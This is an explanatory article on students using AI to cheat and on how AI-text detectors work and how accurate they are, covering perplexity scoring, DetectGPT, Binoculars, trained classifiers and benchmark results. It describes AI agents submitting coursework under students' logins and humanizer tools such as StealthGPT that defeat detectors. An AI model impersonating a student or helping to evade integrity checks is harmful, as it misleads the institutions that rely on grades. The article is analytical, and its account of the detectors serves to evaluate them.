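# AI Tools Against AI Cheating in Assessment: Detectors, Graders and Other Integrity Checks

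## What is an assessment supposed to show, and how is AI misused in it?

Schools and universities set essays, exams and projects to find out what students know and can do. Employers, licensing bodies and other universities rely on the resulting grades. Since OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, students have been able to hand some or all of this work to a large language model (LLM), an AI system trained on text that writes by repeatedly predicting the next word or part of a word. Institutions have responded partly by using AI themselves to estimate whether a machine wrote an essay, monitor students during online exams, mark work, or question students about it aloud. An integrity check is any tool or procedure used to establish that assessed work is the student's own.

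When a history student hands in an essay on the causes of the First World War, the marker uses it to infer how well the student can weigh evidence and build an argument. That ability is the construct, the knowledge or skill that the assessor wants to measure. Validity is the degree to which evidence supports what someone concludes from the result, so it is a property of the conclusion rather than the essay. A well-argued essay shows that the student argues well only if the student did the arguing. Teachers could usually leave that premise unstated, because hiring a ghostwriter cost money and copying left traces.

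The construct also determines how much harm outside help does. If the marker wants to assess historical reasoning, a program that corrects the student's prepositions does little harm. In an English composition course, the same corrections replace part of what the marker is trying to measure.

### From corrected grammar to whole courses

Unauthorised language editing replaces the least of the student's own work. The student writes the essay, and an LLM corrects the grammar and smooths the phrasing without changing the ideas or their order.

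Drafting goes further, because the model turns the student's notes or outline into prose. A student who skips this step may miss problems in their ideas, since writers often discover that two ideas do not fit together only when they try to put them into one paragraph. Drafting also seems to be where students most often use AI. Times Higher Education's *AI usage higher among American students, finds Turnitin* (2026) reports a poll by Turnitin, the largest seller of plagiarism software to universities, in which 43% of students named the drafting stage, against 18% for proofreading and 11% for getting started.

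In whole-text generation, a student gives the model the assignment and submits the output. The essay then shows almost nothing about how well the student knows the subject. Few written tasks are now too hard for AI to complete this way. A committee at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) concluded that AI can complete "almost" all written assignments for its undergraduates, according to *AI can complete ‘almost’ all written assignments for MIT undergrads, report says* (Spitalniak, 2026).

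Live AI answers during an exam defeat a different protection, the time limit, which used to restrict how much help a student could find, even at home with the books open. According to *Early Prediction of AI-Assisted Cheating Risk in Online Exams Through Learning Analytics* (2026), multimodal tools, which accept images as well as text, and browser extensions have reduced the effort of getting unauthorised help in online assessments. Instructors generally set exams to see what students can do unaided, so this kind of help directly affects what the exam is meant to measure.

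The most complete replacement comes from an AI agent, an AI system that can operate a computer by itself, for example to open a course page and complete a quiz. Many colleges run their courses through Canvas, a website that holds the readings, quizzes and discussion boards and collects students' work. Faculty at California's community colleges have reported agents that log in to Canvas with a student's credentials, move through the course and submit assignments. CVC's *Safeguarding Academic Integrity in the Age of Agentic AI* (2025) describes the submitted work as mostly indistinguishable from human activity. The educator Anna Mills tried this with Comet, Perplexity's web browser with a built-in agent, in a free Canvas account that held no student data. She writes in *The time to reckon with AI agents in digital learning spaces* that it "jumped right into completing quizzes".

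IT之家's *智能体成“逃课神器”？* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology news site, relays an August 2026 New York Times report about American students who have an agent complete entire online courses while they use their phones or play games. Besides essays, an agent can falsify all the other evidence of a student's work, including the page visits and discussion posts that might otherwise have helped an instructor notice the student's absence.

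### The same act under different rules

None of these acts is misconduct everywhere. One lecturer bans AI outright, another allows it for brainstorming, and a third requires students to draft with it and criticise the result. Guidance in the University of Missouri System's *AI Agents* suggests that instructors who allow AI for some purposes may still want to ban agents explicitly. Turnitin's *"Responsible" Use of AI in Education is a Range* (2026) reports that fewer than half of institutions have an AI policy. University leaders have been "all over the map" about how to respond, according to The Star's *MIT report warns AI is causing 'cognitive surrender.'* (2026), which adds that students can find this very confusing.

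Misuse is AI use that breaks the rules of a particular assessment. This is separate from whether the use makes the work weaker evidence of the student's ability. A lecturer who permits AI drafting and then reads the essays as evidence of unaided writing has a validity problem, though nobody has cheated. A student who breaks a no-AI rule by having an LLM fix the commas in a chemistry report has cheated, but the report is still decent evidence of what the student knows about chemistry.

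### Why plagiarism software does not solve the problem

Universities already had text-matching software for catching copied work when ChatGPT appeared. The software breaks a submission into short sequences of words and looks these up in an index of web pages, publications and earlier student papers. It then reports the passages that match and what share of the submission they make up. A person still has to decide whether a match is plagiarism, a properly marked quotation or a phrase common in the field.

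An LLM writes new text a word or so at a time. It occasionally reproduces a memorised passage, but an ordinary generated essay has no source for plagiarism software to find, and two students who enter the same assignment will usually get different wording.

Turnitin's matching figures fit this. In the three years before ChatGPT's release, 6.86% of submissions shared more than 80% of their text with existing sources. Turnitin reported that the share was 6.16% from April 2023 to April 2026, and that about nine in ten of those papers mainly matched other students' work. Copying continued at nearly the same rate while AI-written essays spread, and the similarity score detected almost none of those essays.

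The evidence is also of a different kind. When software matches copied text to a source, the marker can compare the two passages. Generated text has no source passage to compare it with, so the marker has only an estimate of whether AI wrote it.

### Detectors and their errors

A detector is software that produces such an estimate: it judges from a finished text whether an AI system wrote it, typically by measuring features of the wording and turning them into a score. Someone must then choose a threshold, the score above which the detector flags a text. Imagine that a university tests a detector on 200 essays whose origin it knows, with these invented results:

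| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 100 human-written essays | 2 | 98 |
| 100 AI-written essays | 80 | 20 |

The false positive rate is the share of human-written texts that the detector flags, here 2%. The false negative rate is the share of AI-written texts that it fails to flag, here 20%, so the detection rate is 80%. Lowering one error rate tends to raise the other. If the university raises the threshold, the detector might flag only one of the human essays, but it might also catch only 65 of the AI ones. When a vendor advertises a very low false positive rate, customers therefore also need to know the false negative rate.

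The table also has a base rate, the share of submitted work that is AI-written. It is 50% in this test because the university chose equal numbers of AI-written and human-written essays. In a real class, nobody knows the base rate. Even if a detector's two error rates stay the same, the share of its flags that are wrong depends on the base rate, and if no student used AI, every flag is wrong.

A small false positive rate can also affect many students. *AI detectors and the fairness gap*, by Do, who runs an education-technology company, recounts that Vanderbilt University had run about 75,000 papers through Turnitin in a year. Using Turnitin's reported false positive rate of about 1%, the university estimated that some 750 pieces of real student work had been wrongly flagged, and it switched the detector off. At that rate, 750 is the maximum, because the rate applies only to papers that humans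 wrote. If a tenth of the 75,000 had been AI-written, the figure would be 675.

### How the contest developed

The problem is slightly older than ChatGPT. Around 2021, Christian Kästner, who teaches a software course at Carnegie Mellon University, tried OpenAI's earlier model GPT-3 on his reading quizzes. It gave convincing answers that met the marking criteria, although it had never seen the assigned paper. He writes in *How I changed teaching after AI managed to do all my homework* (Kästner, 2026) that he changed nothing at the time.

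ChatGPT made the same ability widely available in late 2022, and detectors followed within weeks. Edward Tian, then an undergraduate at Princeton University, launched GPTZero in January 2023. In April, Turnitin added a detector to its service, which thousands of institutions already used. Other companies then began to sell humanizers, tools that rewrite AI text so that detectors classify it as human writing.

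Agents that can operate a web browser came later. They were not yet widely available in July and August 2025, according to *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026), a study of AI use by survey respondents. By February 2026, the study could test three commercial ones, from Google, Anthropic and Perplexity. That same month, entrepreneur Advait Paliwal launched Einstein, an agent designed to connect with Canvas. It was openly marketed as a product that would log in and do a student's classwork, according to 404 Media's *What's the Point of School When AI Can Do Your Homework?* Canvas's owner sent a cease-and-desist letter and the site came down, according to trade press reports cited in the UCLA Faculty Association's *Straws in the Wind* (2026).

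Removing one product does not remove the capability, since general-purpose agents can do much the same. Blackboard, which sells a rival to Canvas, conceded in *Responding to the Threat of AI Agents in Pedagogy* (2026) that vendors of learning software cannot identify or block these agents on their own. Five years after his quiz experiment, Kästner found that agents could do every assignment in his course, and he no longer uses anything done at home to test understanding.

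### How much students use AI, and how much of that is misuse

The best recent survey comes from the Higher Education Policy Institute (HEPI), a British think tank. For it, Stephenson and Armstrong (2026), in *Student Generative AI Survey 2026*, analysed a poll of 1,054 full-time UK undergraduates from December 2025. Some 95% used AI in some way and 94% had used it to help with assessed work, up from 89% a year earlier and just over half the year before that. Those are the figures that make headlines, and they say very little about cheating. The breakdown is more useful:

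| Use of AI in preparing assessed work | Have done it | Consider it acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Explaining concepts | 61% | 58% |
| Summarising an article | 49% | 50% |
| Suggesting research ideas | 40% | 46% |
| Structuring thoughts | 39% | 43% |
| Generating text, then editing it | 25% | 23% |
| Including AI text directly | 12% | 15% |

Most of the uses students report are more like asking a tutor for help than having someone else write the work. Even the bottom rows do not count only misconduct, because some courses now encourage or require AI. Of the students surveyed, 37% agreed that their institution encourages them to use it, and 36% disagreed. Still, the share who had put AI text directly into assessed work rose from 3% in 2024 to 8% in 2025 and 12% in 2026. The size of each increase is uncertain, because a different organisation ran the 2024 poll and the margin of error is about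 three points, but there is little doubt that the share is rising. The question asked what students had *ever* done, so it counts a single lapse the same as a habit. On the other hand, some students will not admit misuse to a pollster, so the figures may be too low.

Turnitin's *US Higher Education Students Outsourcing Writing to AI at Twice the Rate* (July 2026) estimates AI use from the essays students submit. Between October 2025 and April 2026, Turnitin's detector scored 19.4% of higher-education submissions in the United States as more than 80% AI-written, compared with 9.8% in the United Kingdom and 10.2% in Australia. The US sample alone contained 33 million submissions. Times Higher Education reported that about half of the US submissions showed at least some AI writing.

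A large sample does not correct a biased instrument, though, and Turnitin sells the detector used here. Every figure includes any human writing the detector wrongly flagged and leaves out any AI writing it missed. The figures also cover only work that institutions chose to run through the detector, and they do not distinguish students who cheated from students who followed instructions. In *The integrity panic is bigger than the problem*, Borek (2026), a senior director at Turnitin writing about Australia, does not read the numbers as evidence of mass cheating and calls heavy, inappropriate use a minority behaviour.

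The British figures from the two sources are hard to reconcile. If only 12% of students have ever included AI text directly, those students would have to do it almost every time for nearly 10% of all submissions to be mostly AI-written. Students may under-report, or the detector may flag too much. Much of the text that students generate and then edit, which 25% admit to doing, could also still score above 80%. The published numbers are not enough to tell which explanation is right, and probably more than one is.

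Comparisons over time have a similar weakness. Turnitin (2026) reports that its detector rated 3.3% of English-language submissions as at least 80% AI-written between April and August 2023, and 14.8% between October 2025 and February 2026. The company used its original detector for the first figure and its latest version for the second. Student use has surely grown, but some of the rise may come from the newer version catching text that the original missed.

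## How does an AI-text detector reach its verdict?

Detectors score the wording of a finished text in two main ways. The older way measures how predictable the text is to a language model. The newer way uses a trained classifier, a program that learns to sort texts into categories from labelled examples, in this case large collections of human and AI writing. Turnitin, GPTZero and the New York company Pangram all now use trained classifiers. The predictability methods are still the best place to start, because a reader can work through them by hand and trained classifiers partly pick up the same differences.

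### Scoring predictability

An LLM generates text by assigning a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word) and usually picking one of the likelier ones. Human writers choose words for other reasons and use unlikely ones more often. A detector can use this difference by running a text through a model and recording the probability the model assigns to each token, given the tokens before it.

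Perplexity condenses those probabilities into one number. It is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token. For a text of L tokens with probabilities p₁ to p_L:

perplexity = exp( −(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_L) / L )

Suppose a model gives the four tokens of one string the probabilities 0.5, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.5. The negative natural logarithms average 0.866, and the exponential of that average, the perplexity, is about 2.4. In a second string the probabilities are 0.5, 0.02, 0.25 and 0.1. The average rises to 2.074 and the perplexity to about 8.0, as if the model were choosing among eight equally likely tokens at each step. The token with probability 0.02 accounts for nearly half of the second string's total, so one unusual word can greatly change the score of a short text.

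The simplest detector flags any text whose perplexity falls below a threshold. Developers soon added burstiness, which is how much perplexity varies across a text. For example, the sentences of one essay might have perplexities of 20, 22, 19 and 21, and those of another 8, 45, 12 and 17. Both essays average 20.5, but the standard deviation is about 1 in the first and 14.5 in the second. Human writing tends to look more like the second essay, with predictable sentences next to surprising ones.

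*Detecting the Machine* (Baidya, Baidya and Chawla, 2026) provides independent support for both measures. It compared detection methods on answers written by people, by ChatGPT and by the small open model Mistral-7B. The AI answers had systematically lower perplexity. In a classifier with more than 60 hand-built features, the two most informative were the variation in perplexity between sentences and the density of stock AI phrases.

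The first version of GPTZero used both perplexity and burstiness, which the company described in *What is Perplexity and Burstiness* as the first layer of its detector. But a fixed cut-off fails when a text is predictable for reasons unrelated to who wrote it. *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier* (Emi and Spero, 2024) gives the Declaration of Independence as an example. The Declaration appears in language models' training data, so they assign its wording high probabilities, and a perplexity test misclassifies it as machine-written.

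### Comparing a text with a baseline

Two research methods kept the probabilities but replaced the fixed cut-off with a comparison.

Mitchell, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *DetectGPT*, compared each text with slightly altered versions of itself. They objected that average log-probability ignores how a text's probability shifts when the wording changes a little. A model that keeps choosing likely tokens tends to produce a passage near a local peak in the probability it assigns, so almost any small edit makes the passage less probable. A human passage does not usually sit on such a peak, and an edit may raise or lower its probability.

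The test has three steps. First, a separate model called T5 produces rewrites: the program blanks out random two-word spans, covering 15% of the words, and T5 fills the gaps. In the main experiments the team made 100 such rewrites per passage. Next, the suspected source model computes the log-probability of the original, x, and of every rewrite, x̃. The last step is to take the difference:

d(x) = log p(x) − average of log p(x̃)

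The method then divides d, the average drop in log-probability from the passage to its rewrites, by the standard deviation of the rewrites' log-probabilities. It flags the passage if the result exceeds a threshold. In an invented example, an AI passage might have a log-probability of −120 while its rewrites average −131 with a standard deviation of 4, which gives a score of 11 / 4, or 2.75. A human passage at −150, whose rewrites average −151 with a standard deviation of 5, scores only 0.2. The human passage scores lower because rewriting reduces its log-probability by only 1 on average, not because it is less probable overall.

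Mitchell and colleagues also wanted to avoid the weaknesses of the trained classifiers of the time, which tended to overfit to the topics in their training data and needed retraining for each new source model. DetectGPT is "zero-shot", meaning it needs no examples of human or AI writing. It does need probabilities from the model that wrote the text, which ChatGPT's interface did not supply. Another model's probabilities can be used instead, with some loss of accuracy. Scoring 100 rewrites is also slow, but a successor, *Fast-DetectGPT* (2023), cut most of that time.

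Binoculars addresses a different problem, which is that a detector has the text but not the prompt. *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars* (Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of asking GPT-4 for a few sentences about a capybara that is an astrophysicist. The words "capybara" and "astrophysicist" are expected given that request, but without it the combination looks very improbable, so a perplexity test classifies the passage as human writing. An unusual essay question can have the same effect, because it produces unusual text whoever answers it.

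The solution is to estimate how much unpredictability the context would produce anyway. Binoculars runs the text through two closely related models, M₁ and M₂, and divides one quantity by another:

B = log-perplexity / log-cross-perplexity

log-perplexity = −(1/L) Σᵢ log M₁(xᵢ)

log-cross-perplexity = −(1/L) Σᵢ Σᵥ M₁(v) log M₂(v)

Here i runs over the positions in the text, xᵢ is the token at position i, and v runs over every token in the vocabulary. The numerator depends on the tokens the writer chose. The denominator averages over all the tokens that could have come next at each position, weighting M₂'s log-probabilities by M₁'s probabilities. This average is high where the context allows many continuations and low where the next word is nearly fixed.

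Suppose two texts both have a log-perplexity of 2.4, so perplexity alone cannot separate them. If their cross-perplexities are 3.2 and 2.4, their scores are 0.75 and 1.0. Hans and colleagues set the threshold at 0.901 and count lower scores as machine text, so Binoculars would flag only the first. The capybara passage scored 0.73, so Binoculars correctly classified it as machine text, although its raw perplexity was well above the average for both human and machine text.

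The original versions of these methods have become less reliable as language models have changed. In a test by GPTZero's own staff on text from late-2025 models such as GPT-5.2, Binoculars was at best slightly better than chance on scientific abstracts and reviews, though it did better on essays. The staff's explanation is that Binoculars and similar methods compute their scores with old open models, whose probabilities no longer match the output of the newest closed models. GPTZero had an interest in that result, but the explanation is plausible because the approach depends on a scoring model that resembles the model that wrote the text.

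*Zero-Shot Detection of LLM-Generated Text via Implicit Reward Model* (2026) improved on Binoculars in a standard benchmark by replacing perplexity with a reward score, the kind developers use to estimate which answers people would prefer. *AdaDetectGPT* adds a component learned from training data to the log-probabilities, so the two families of detector now overlap.

### Training a classifier

Commercial vendors had mostly switched to trained classifiers by then. According to GPTZero's *How do I interpret burstiness or perplexity?*, the company stopped using both measures in autumn 2023. Emi and Spero, who work for Pangram, argue that probability-based features were weakest on text from the GPT-4 family, the most capable models of the day. Almost everything known about how the commercial classifiers work comes from the vendors, who publish an outline but keep the details secret.

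Developers train a classifier, which is a neural network, on texts labeled as human-written or AI-written. The network converts each text into a long list of numbers and then into a score, and the training program adjusts the network's weights whenever the score doesn't match the label. After millions of rounds, texts with similar styles end up with similar numbers. GPTZero's simplified public explainer describes the result as two overlapping bell curves. Wherever the developers set the threshold, some texts in the overlap will be misclassified.

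A detector's training examples must be correctly labeled as human or AI. Pangram began with about 28 million human documents, all from collections dating from 2021 or earlier, before AI text was common. The AI half is harder, because if an AI sample differs from the human sample in topic or length, the network learns that difference instead of how AI writing differs from human writing. Baidya and colleagues note that LLM answers are systematically longer than human ones, so a classifier can score well by learning length alone. To prevent this, they matched each human answer with an AI answer within 20% of its word count.

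Pangram's version of this precaution is the "mirror prompt". The developers ask an LLM to suggest a title for a student essay, then ask for a new essay with that title and about the same length. Sometimes they also supply the student's opening sentences, which makes the new essay's style closer to the original's. They remove giveaways such as a cheerful line announcing the essay. If the matching works, the remaining difference should be between how a person and an LLM handle the same task.

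Formatting can also mislead a classifier. *GPTZero*, the company's technical paper (Adam, Cui and colleagues, 2026), shows a public dataset in which the human scientific papers are all in lower case with stray spaces around the punctuation, while the AI versions have normal capitals and spacing. A network trained on that data could reach high accuracy by checking for capital letters, but it would be useless on real essays. GPTZero's staff look for such shortcuts by running statistical tests and reading samples.

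More data eventually stops helping. Emi and Spero found that accuracy levelled off at around 40,000 examples per type of writing, because most texts are easy to classify and the network learns nothing further from them. Their answer was hard-negative mining. "Negative" here means human-written, and a hard negative is a human text that the classifier wrongly flags. The procedure is a loop:

1. Train a first classifier on 360,000 examples, half of them human texts and half their AI mirrors.
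2. Run it over the remaining pool of human documents and collect the ones it flags.
3. Take up to 10,000 of these false positives from each type of writing, and generate an AI mirror for every one.
4. Add both to the training set, retrain, and repeat until the classifier stops improving.

Training therefore concentrates on human writing that looks like AI writing. On documents that the developers had kept out of training, the false positive rate fell from 2.29% to 0.02%. Pangram, the vendor, measured this in 2024 on its own data, and the evidence is weakest for student essays. Pangram had too few of them for mining, so it left them out of the loop. The report's table nevertheless shows their false positive rate falling from 0.75% to 0.04%, while according to the accompanying text, performance on student writing did not change.

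Student essays are scarce in both the pool Pangram used for its mining step and GPTZero's training data. Pangram's pool held 23,000 student essays, less than a tenth of one per cent of the total, and 15 million reviews. GPTZero's training data has about 234,000 essays among more than 28 million documents, although it also includes 1.25 million academic texts. The shortage matters because a classifier is most reliable on the kind of text it trained on. Baidya and colleagues found near-perfect results when training and test texts came from the same collection, and a decline in every case when they did not. Pangram's best counter-evidence is that its classifier made few errors on email, which the developers had deliberately kept out of training. It takes independent tests to show how well detectors do on real coursework.

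Turnitin has more student writing than anyone, and its current documentation describes a classifier trained on the company's own academic corpus. Like most recent language models, the classifier uses a transformer, a type of neural network that processes each word in relation to the words around it. The company states that nobody programmed the classifier to measure perplexity or burstiness, but also that it learns differences in word probability. These statements are compatible because a network can learn that predictable wording suggests AI without ever calculating perplexity. The drawback is that Turnitin often cannot explain a particular result feature by feature, whereas a perplexity score can be traced to individual words.

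A classifier also needs new examples as new LLMs appear. Turnitin publishes a list of the models it can detect, and the newest entries date from March 2026. GPTZero regularly generates new text from the main commercial models and uses complaints about its results to find the kinds of writing it handles badly.

Some teachers ask a chatbot whether an essay is AI-written instead of using a detector. Baidya and colleagues tested this approach with models of several sizes, and it performed far worse than a trained classifier.

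### From sentence scores to a document verdict

The vendor converts the network's raw output into a percentage or a label before a teacher sees it, and the conversion varies by product.

In October 2026 Turnitin changed how its detector assesses English text. The classifier now scores each sentence from 0 to 1, taking the surrounding text into account, and the software labels a sentence as AI if its score exceeds a threshold. The document's percentage is the share of evaluated sentences with that label. Headings, lists, references, tables and code do not count, so in a lab report the percentage may describe only a small part of what the student submitted. Turnitin does not process English texts with fewer than 300 words of ordinary prose. It replaces any result from 1% to 19% with an asterisk because false positives are a particular risk in this range.

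GPTZero scores the whole document as well as its sentences. If a text is too long for the network, GPTZero splits it into sections, scores each one and combines the results. Adam and colleagues mention the average, the median and the maximum as possible ways to combine them, but don't state which one GPTZero uses. The choice can decide the verdict. If three sections have AI scores of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9, the average is about 0.37, the median 0.1 and the maximum 0.9. Finally, GPTZero adjusts the scores to reduce false positives.

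GPTZero outputs three probabilities, for "human", "AI" and "mixed". It added the third class because a detector with only two gives ambiguous results. A score of 50% could mean high confidence that half the text is AI-written, or no evidence either way about who wrote any of it. With the mixed class, GPTZero can report high confidence that a document combines the two, and state how many sentences are probably AI-written.

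Pangram reports shares of the document. By Adam and colleagues' description, these cover text that is AI-generated, text that AI has polished, and text by a human. The same headline figure therefore has at least three meanings:

| Detector | What "60% AI" would mean |
|---|---|
| Turnitin | 60% of the evaluated sentences scored above the threshold |
| GPTZero | The model assigns a 60% probability to the "AI" class for the text as a whole |
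| Pangram | 60% of the text is classified as AI-generated, with separate shares for AI-assisted and human text |

Turnitin's score is the percentage of evaluated sentences that it labels as AI, so an essay with 30 of its 50 sentences labeled scores 60%. The score is the same whether those 30 sentences barely passed the threshold or scored close to 1, so it doesn't show how sure the classifier was. A 60% score from Turnitin or any other detector also doesn't mean there is a 60% probability that the student cheated. Turnitin warns that its score can be too low because it tries to avoid false positives, so a document scored at 50% could contain as much as 65% AI writing.

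GPTZero's figure does express confidence, and the company reports error rates of below 2% for results marked "highly confident", around 10% for "moderately confident", and 14% or more for "uncertain". Those rates would apply to a particular class only if its share of AI-written work and its kind of writing resembled those of the documents the company based them on.

None of these figures depends on the assessment's rules about AI either. A student who was required to draft with AI can get 100%, while one who pasted in a single forbidden paragraph may get only Turnitin's asterisk. Turnitin therefore states that it does not determine misconduct and that the percentage should not be the sole basis for action against a student.

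A detector can classify lightly edited text very differently from a course's rules. GPTZero treats "polished" text, a human document that an LLM has improved for grammar, spelling, formatting or clarity, as a subtype of AI text. To build training examples, its staff compare the original and polished versions character by character and keep only pairs whose difference falls between a minimum and a maximum. These limits are sensible for training a network, but they have nothing to do with whether a lecturer allows help with grammar. Pangram says its recent versions instead use a scale that starts at fully human and moves through light and moderate AI assistance.

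Highlighted sentences also need careful interpretation, because their meaning depends on the detector. Turnitin highlights passages that its classifier judges to be AI-written or AI-modified. GPTZero's advanced scan marks the sentences that most affected the overall result, in yellow if they pushed it towards AI and in green if they pushed it towards human. A teacher who asks a student to account for one yellow sentence may be asking about a sentence that the classifier would not have flagged on its own. Adam and colleagues acknowledge that the marked sentences are at least correlated with the prediction but do not necessarily cause it.

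### What the score responds to

Both families of detector measure how closely a text resembles AI output. Hans and colleagues state that their score estimates how likely a similar language model *could* have produced the text, which is why a famous human document can be flagged as AI-written. A trained classifier compares the text with a much richer set of patterns, but it too has no information about how the text was written.

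The patterns seem to come largely from an LLM's chat training. Companies first train a model to continue all kinds of text, much of it written by people. Chat training then teaches it to follow instructions and answer like a helpful assistant, which changes its style. *Base Models Look Human To AI Detectors* (Xu, Zhong and colleagues, Carnegie Mellon University, 2026) found that GPTZero and Pangram mostly classify text from models without chat training as human, which suggests that the detectors pick up habits left by that training.

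This fits the success of the reward-based method, since reward scores reflect the preferences that chat training instils. It also helps explain why classifiers can work so well on ordinary chatbot output, as nearly every student who uses AI uses a chat-trained model. But people can have the same habits. Turnitin's documentation warns of false positives in human writing that varies little in structure, repeats itself, or paraphrases without developing new ideas, and many honest student essays do all of these.

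## How often do detectors and human readers judge correctly?

The first detectors after ChatGPT's release did badly in independent tests. *Testing of Detection Tools for AI-Generated Text* (Weber-Wulff, Anohina-Naumeca et al., 2023) reports a spring 2023 test of 14 tools on 54 English texts. Nine researchers each supplied six texts: one they had written in English, one they had written in another language and machine-translated, two taken directly from ChatGPT, one ChatGPT text they had edited by hand, and one reworded by a paraphrasing program. A result counted as correct only if the tool gave a clear verdict. No tool reached 80% accuracy. Turnitin scored highest at 76%, and GPTZero scored 54%. Content at Scale came last at 33%, because it identified every human text but none of the AI ones.

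These averages depend heavily on the mix of texts. The tools recognised 94% of the untranslated human texts and about two-thirds of the unaltered ChatGPT texts, but only 30% of the hand-edited ChatGPT texts and 15% of the paraphrased ones. The edited and paraphrased texts made up a third of the test, and Turnitin classified 35 of the other 36 texts correctly. That is a tiny sample, and Turnitin knew that the documents were part of a test. Still, the best product could already recognise unaltered ChatGPT output in 2023, and most tools erred more often by missing AI text than by flagging human text.

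### Commercial detectors since 2025

Two years later, Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, called the earlier independent tests out of date and ran a much larger one. Both are University of Chicago researchers and declared no financial ties to the vendors. They collected 1,992 human passages from before 2020: 1,000 novel excerpts, 300 news articles, 200 blog posts, 200 Amazon reviews, 192 résumés and 100 restaurant reviews. Average length ranged from 80 words for the Amazon reviews to 967 for the novel excerpts. GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash each wrote a counterpart of similar length for every passage.

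The detectors were three commercial products, Pangram, GPTZero and Originality.ai, and a free one based on RoBERTa, a general-purpose language network, which OpenAI had trained on the output of its old GPT-2 model. For the main comparison, Jabarian and Imas set a separate threshold for each detector and genre, at the point where the detection rate exceeded the false positive rate by the most. The ranges below cover the genres in each length group and, for missed AI text, the four models as well.

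| Detector | Error | Long (novels, résumés) | Medium (news, blogs) | Short (reviews) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | Human text flagged | 0% | 0–0.1% | 0.5–0.8% |
| | AI text missed | 0% | 0–1% | 0–2% |
| Originality.ai | Human text flagged | 0.1–0.3% | 0–0.3% | 1.7–2.2% |
| | AI text missed | 0–0.6% | 0–2.1% | 0–4.5% |
| GPTZero | Human text flagged | 0–0.5% | 0.5–1% | 1–2.4% |
| | AI text missed | 0–3.2% | 0–4.5% | 0.5–7% |
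| RoBERTa | Human text flagged | 53–69% | 65–78% | 31–52% |
| | AI text missed | 0.5–22% | 6–29% | 17–51% |

All three commercial detectors did far better than almost anything in the 2023 test, and the free one was useless. But Jabarian and Imas chose the thresholds using the same passages that they then scored, which inflates every product's results. This matters most for Originality.ai, because its best threshold for novels was 0.003 on a scale from 0 to 1, and no customer would have known to choose that. At an ordinary threshold of 0.5, it missed 37% of Claude Opus 4's passages and 3% of Gemini's. Pangram and GPTZero missed less than 3% of any model's output at that threshold.

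Some of the AI passages were also easy to recognise. The paper includes a short Claude Sonnet 4 sample that no student would submit, in which the chatbot declines to write a joke and offers to help with other wordplay.

The researchers also ran the AI passages through StealthGPT, a humanizer. Pangram then missed at most 5% of any group of passages, Originality.ai up to 21%, and GPTZero between 26% and 77%.

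To help institutions choose between detectors, Jabarian and Imas propose a "policy cap". An institution first decides what false positive rate it will tolerate. It then sets each detector's threshold to stay within that cap, and compares how much AI text each detector misses. The figures below are for the original AI passages, before StealthGPT rewrote them:

| Detector | AI text missed, cap of 0.5% | AI text missed, cap of 1% |
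|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0.1–0.4% | 0.1–0.3% |
| Originality.ai | 0.8–23% | 0.4–14% |
| GPTZero | 100% | 0.2–2.9% |
| RoBERTa | over 99% | over 99% |

GPTZero's 100% miss rate under the 0.5% cap on false positives comes from a handful of human passages. It wrongly flagged about 14 of the 1,992 human passages (0.71%) at every threshold from 0.1 to 0.9, because its scores were nearly all-or-nothing. The cap allows only nine false flags, so GPTZero could meet it only by flagging nothing. With five fewer errors, it would have looked excellent. The policy cap is a sensible way to choose a detector, but an institution with a strict cap needs many thousands of human texts to apply it reliably.

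### Newer models and imitation

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, tested newer models in June 2026. A coding agent gathered 495 passages of about 500 words, all predating ChatGPT, by 99 well-known authors. They were split evenly among blogs, fiction and scientific writing. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro then together wrote 297 passages under each of two conditions. In one, the model received five passages by an author and wrote something new in the same style. In the other, it received only a basic request on the same topic, such as "Write a short story about a lost dog".

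Epoch AI used Pangram 3.3.2, GPTZero's model of 11 May 2026 and Originality.ai Turbo 3.0.2, all at their default settings:

| | Pangram | GPTZero | Originality.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human passages flagged | 0 of 495 | 0 of 495 | 19 of 495 |
| Plainly prompted AI missed | 0 of 297 | 2 of 297 | 1 of 297 |
| Imitations missed | 30 of 297 (10%) | 32 of 297 (11%) | 53 of 297 (18%) |
| Scientific imitations missed | 25 of 99 | 24 of 99 | 29 of 99 |

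Sixteen of Originality.ai's 19 false positives were passages of fiction. The other two detectors had no false positives, but they may still flag human writing occasionally. A detector with an actual false positive rate of 0.6% would make no errors on 495 independent passages about one time in twenty. These passages were also not fully independent, since each author supplied five.

The detection rate depends heavily on the request. The detectors caught the same models' text almost every time when there was no author's style to copy, but they missed a tenth or more of the imitations. Scientific writing was the hardest genre for all three detectors, and Pangram missed 16 of Gemini's 33 scientific imitations, possibly because scientific prose is so conventional that human and machine versions have less room to differ. If so, lab reports may be harder to judge than personal essays, though the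 test included no student work. The miss rates for Pangram and GPTZero count "mixed" verdicts as misses. If these count as detections, the overall miss rates for imitations fall to 6% and 9%.

*Synthetic Sources?* (2026), an independent test from the month before, had similar results on the easy cases. It tested Pangram and GPTZero on 200 human texts, including research abstracts and news articles, and on plain output from three recent models. Neither detector made a mistake. But there are now newer models than those in either test, and vendors can change their detectors without notice, so every figure here will soon be out of date.

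### Real essays

The best evidence on essays written for a real purpose comes from *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (Isley, Gaebler and Goel, 2026), which covers 7,462 applications to an American master's programme in public policy. Each applicant wrote at least five essays of roughly 250 to 500 words. In the three admissions cycles before applicants could have used ChatGPT, 0.8% of applicants had at least one essay that GPTZero labelled "AI" with high confidence. For Pangram, the figure was 0.3%. The researchers found no sign of a higher rate among international applicants.

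These rates are per applicant, so the rates per essay are lower. Both rates also depend on which labels count as flags. When Isley and colleagues included GPTZero's "mixed" and lower-confidence results, the false positive rate per essay rose about tenfold. A university that investigates every "mixed" result is therefore using a much less accurate test than the one the headline figures measure.

The low error rates are also specific to particular products. For *Counterargument for Critical Thinking as Judged by AI and Humans* (2026), researchers ran 36 student submissions through two popular detectors, Grammarly's and ZeroGPT. The two scores for the same text differed by 26 percentage points on average, and in one case by 80. The researchers stopped using the detectors and asked an expert, who identified one submission as largely AI-written, and the student admitted it.

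### When the writing changes

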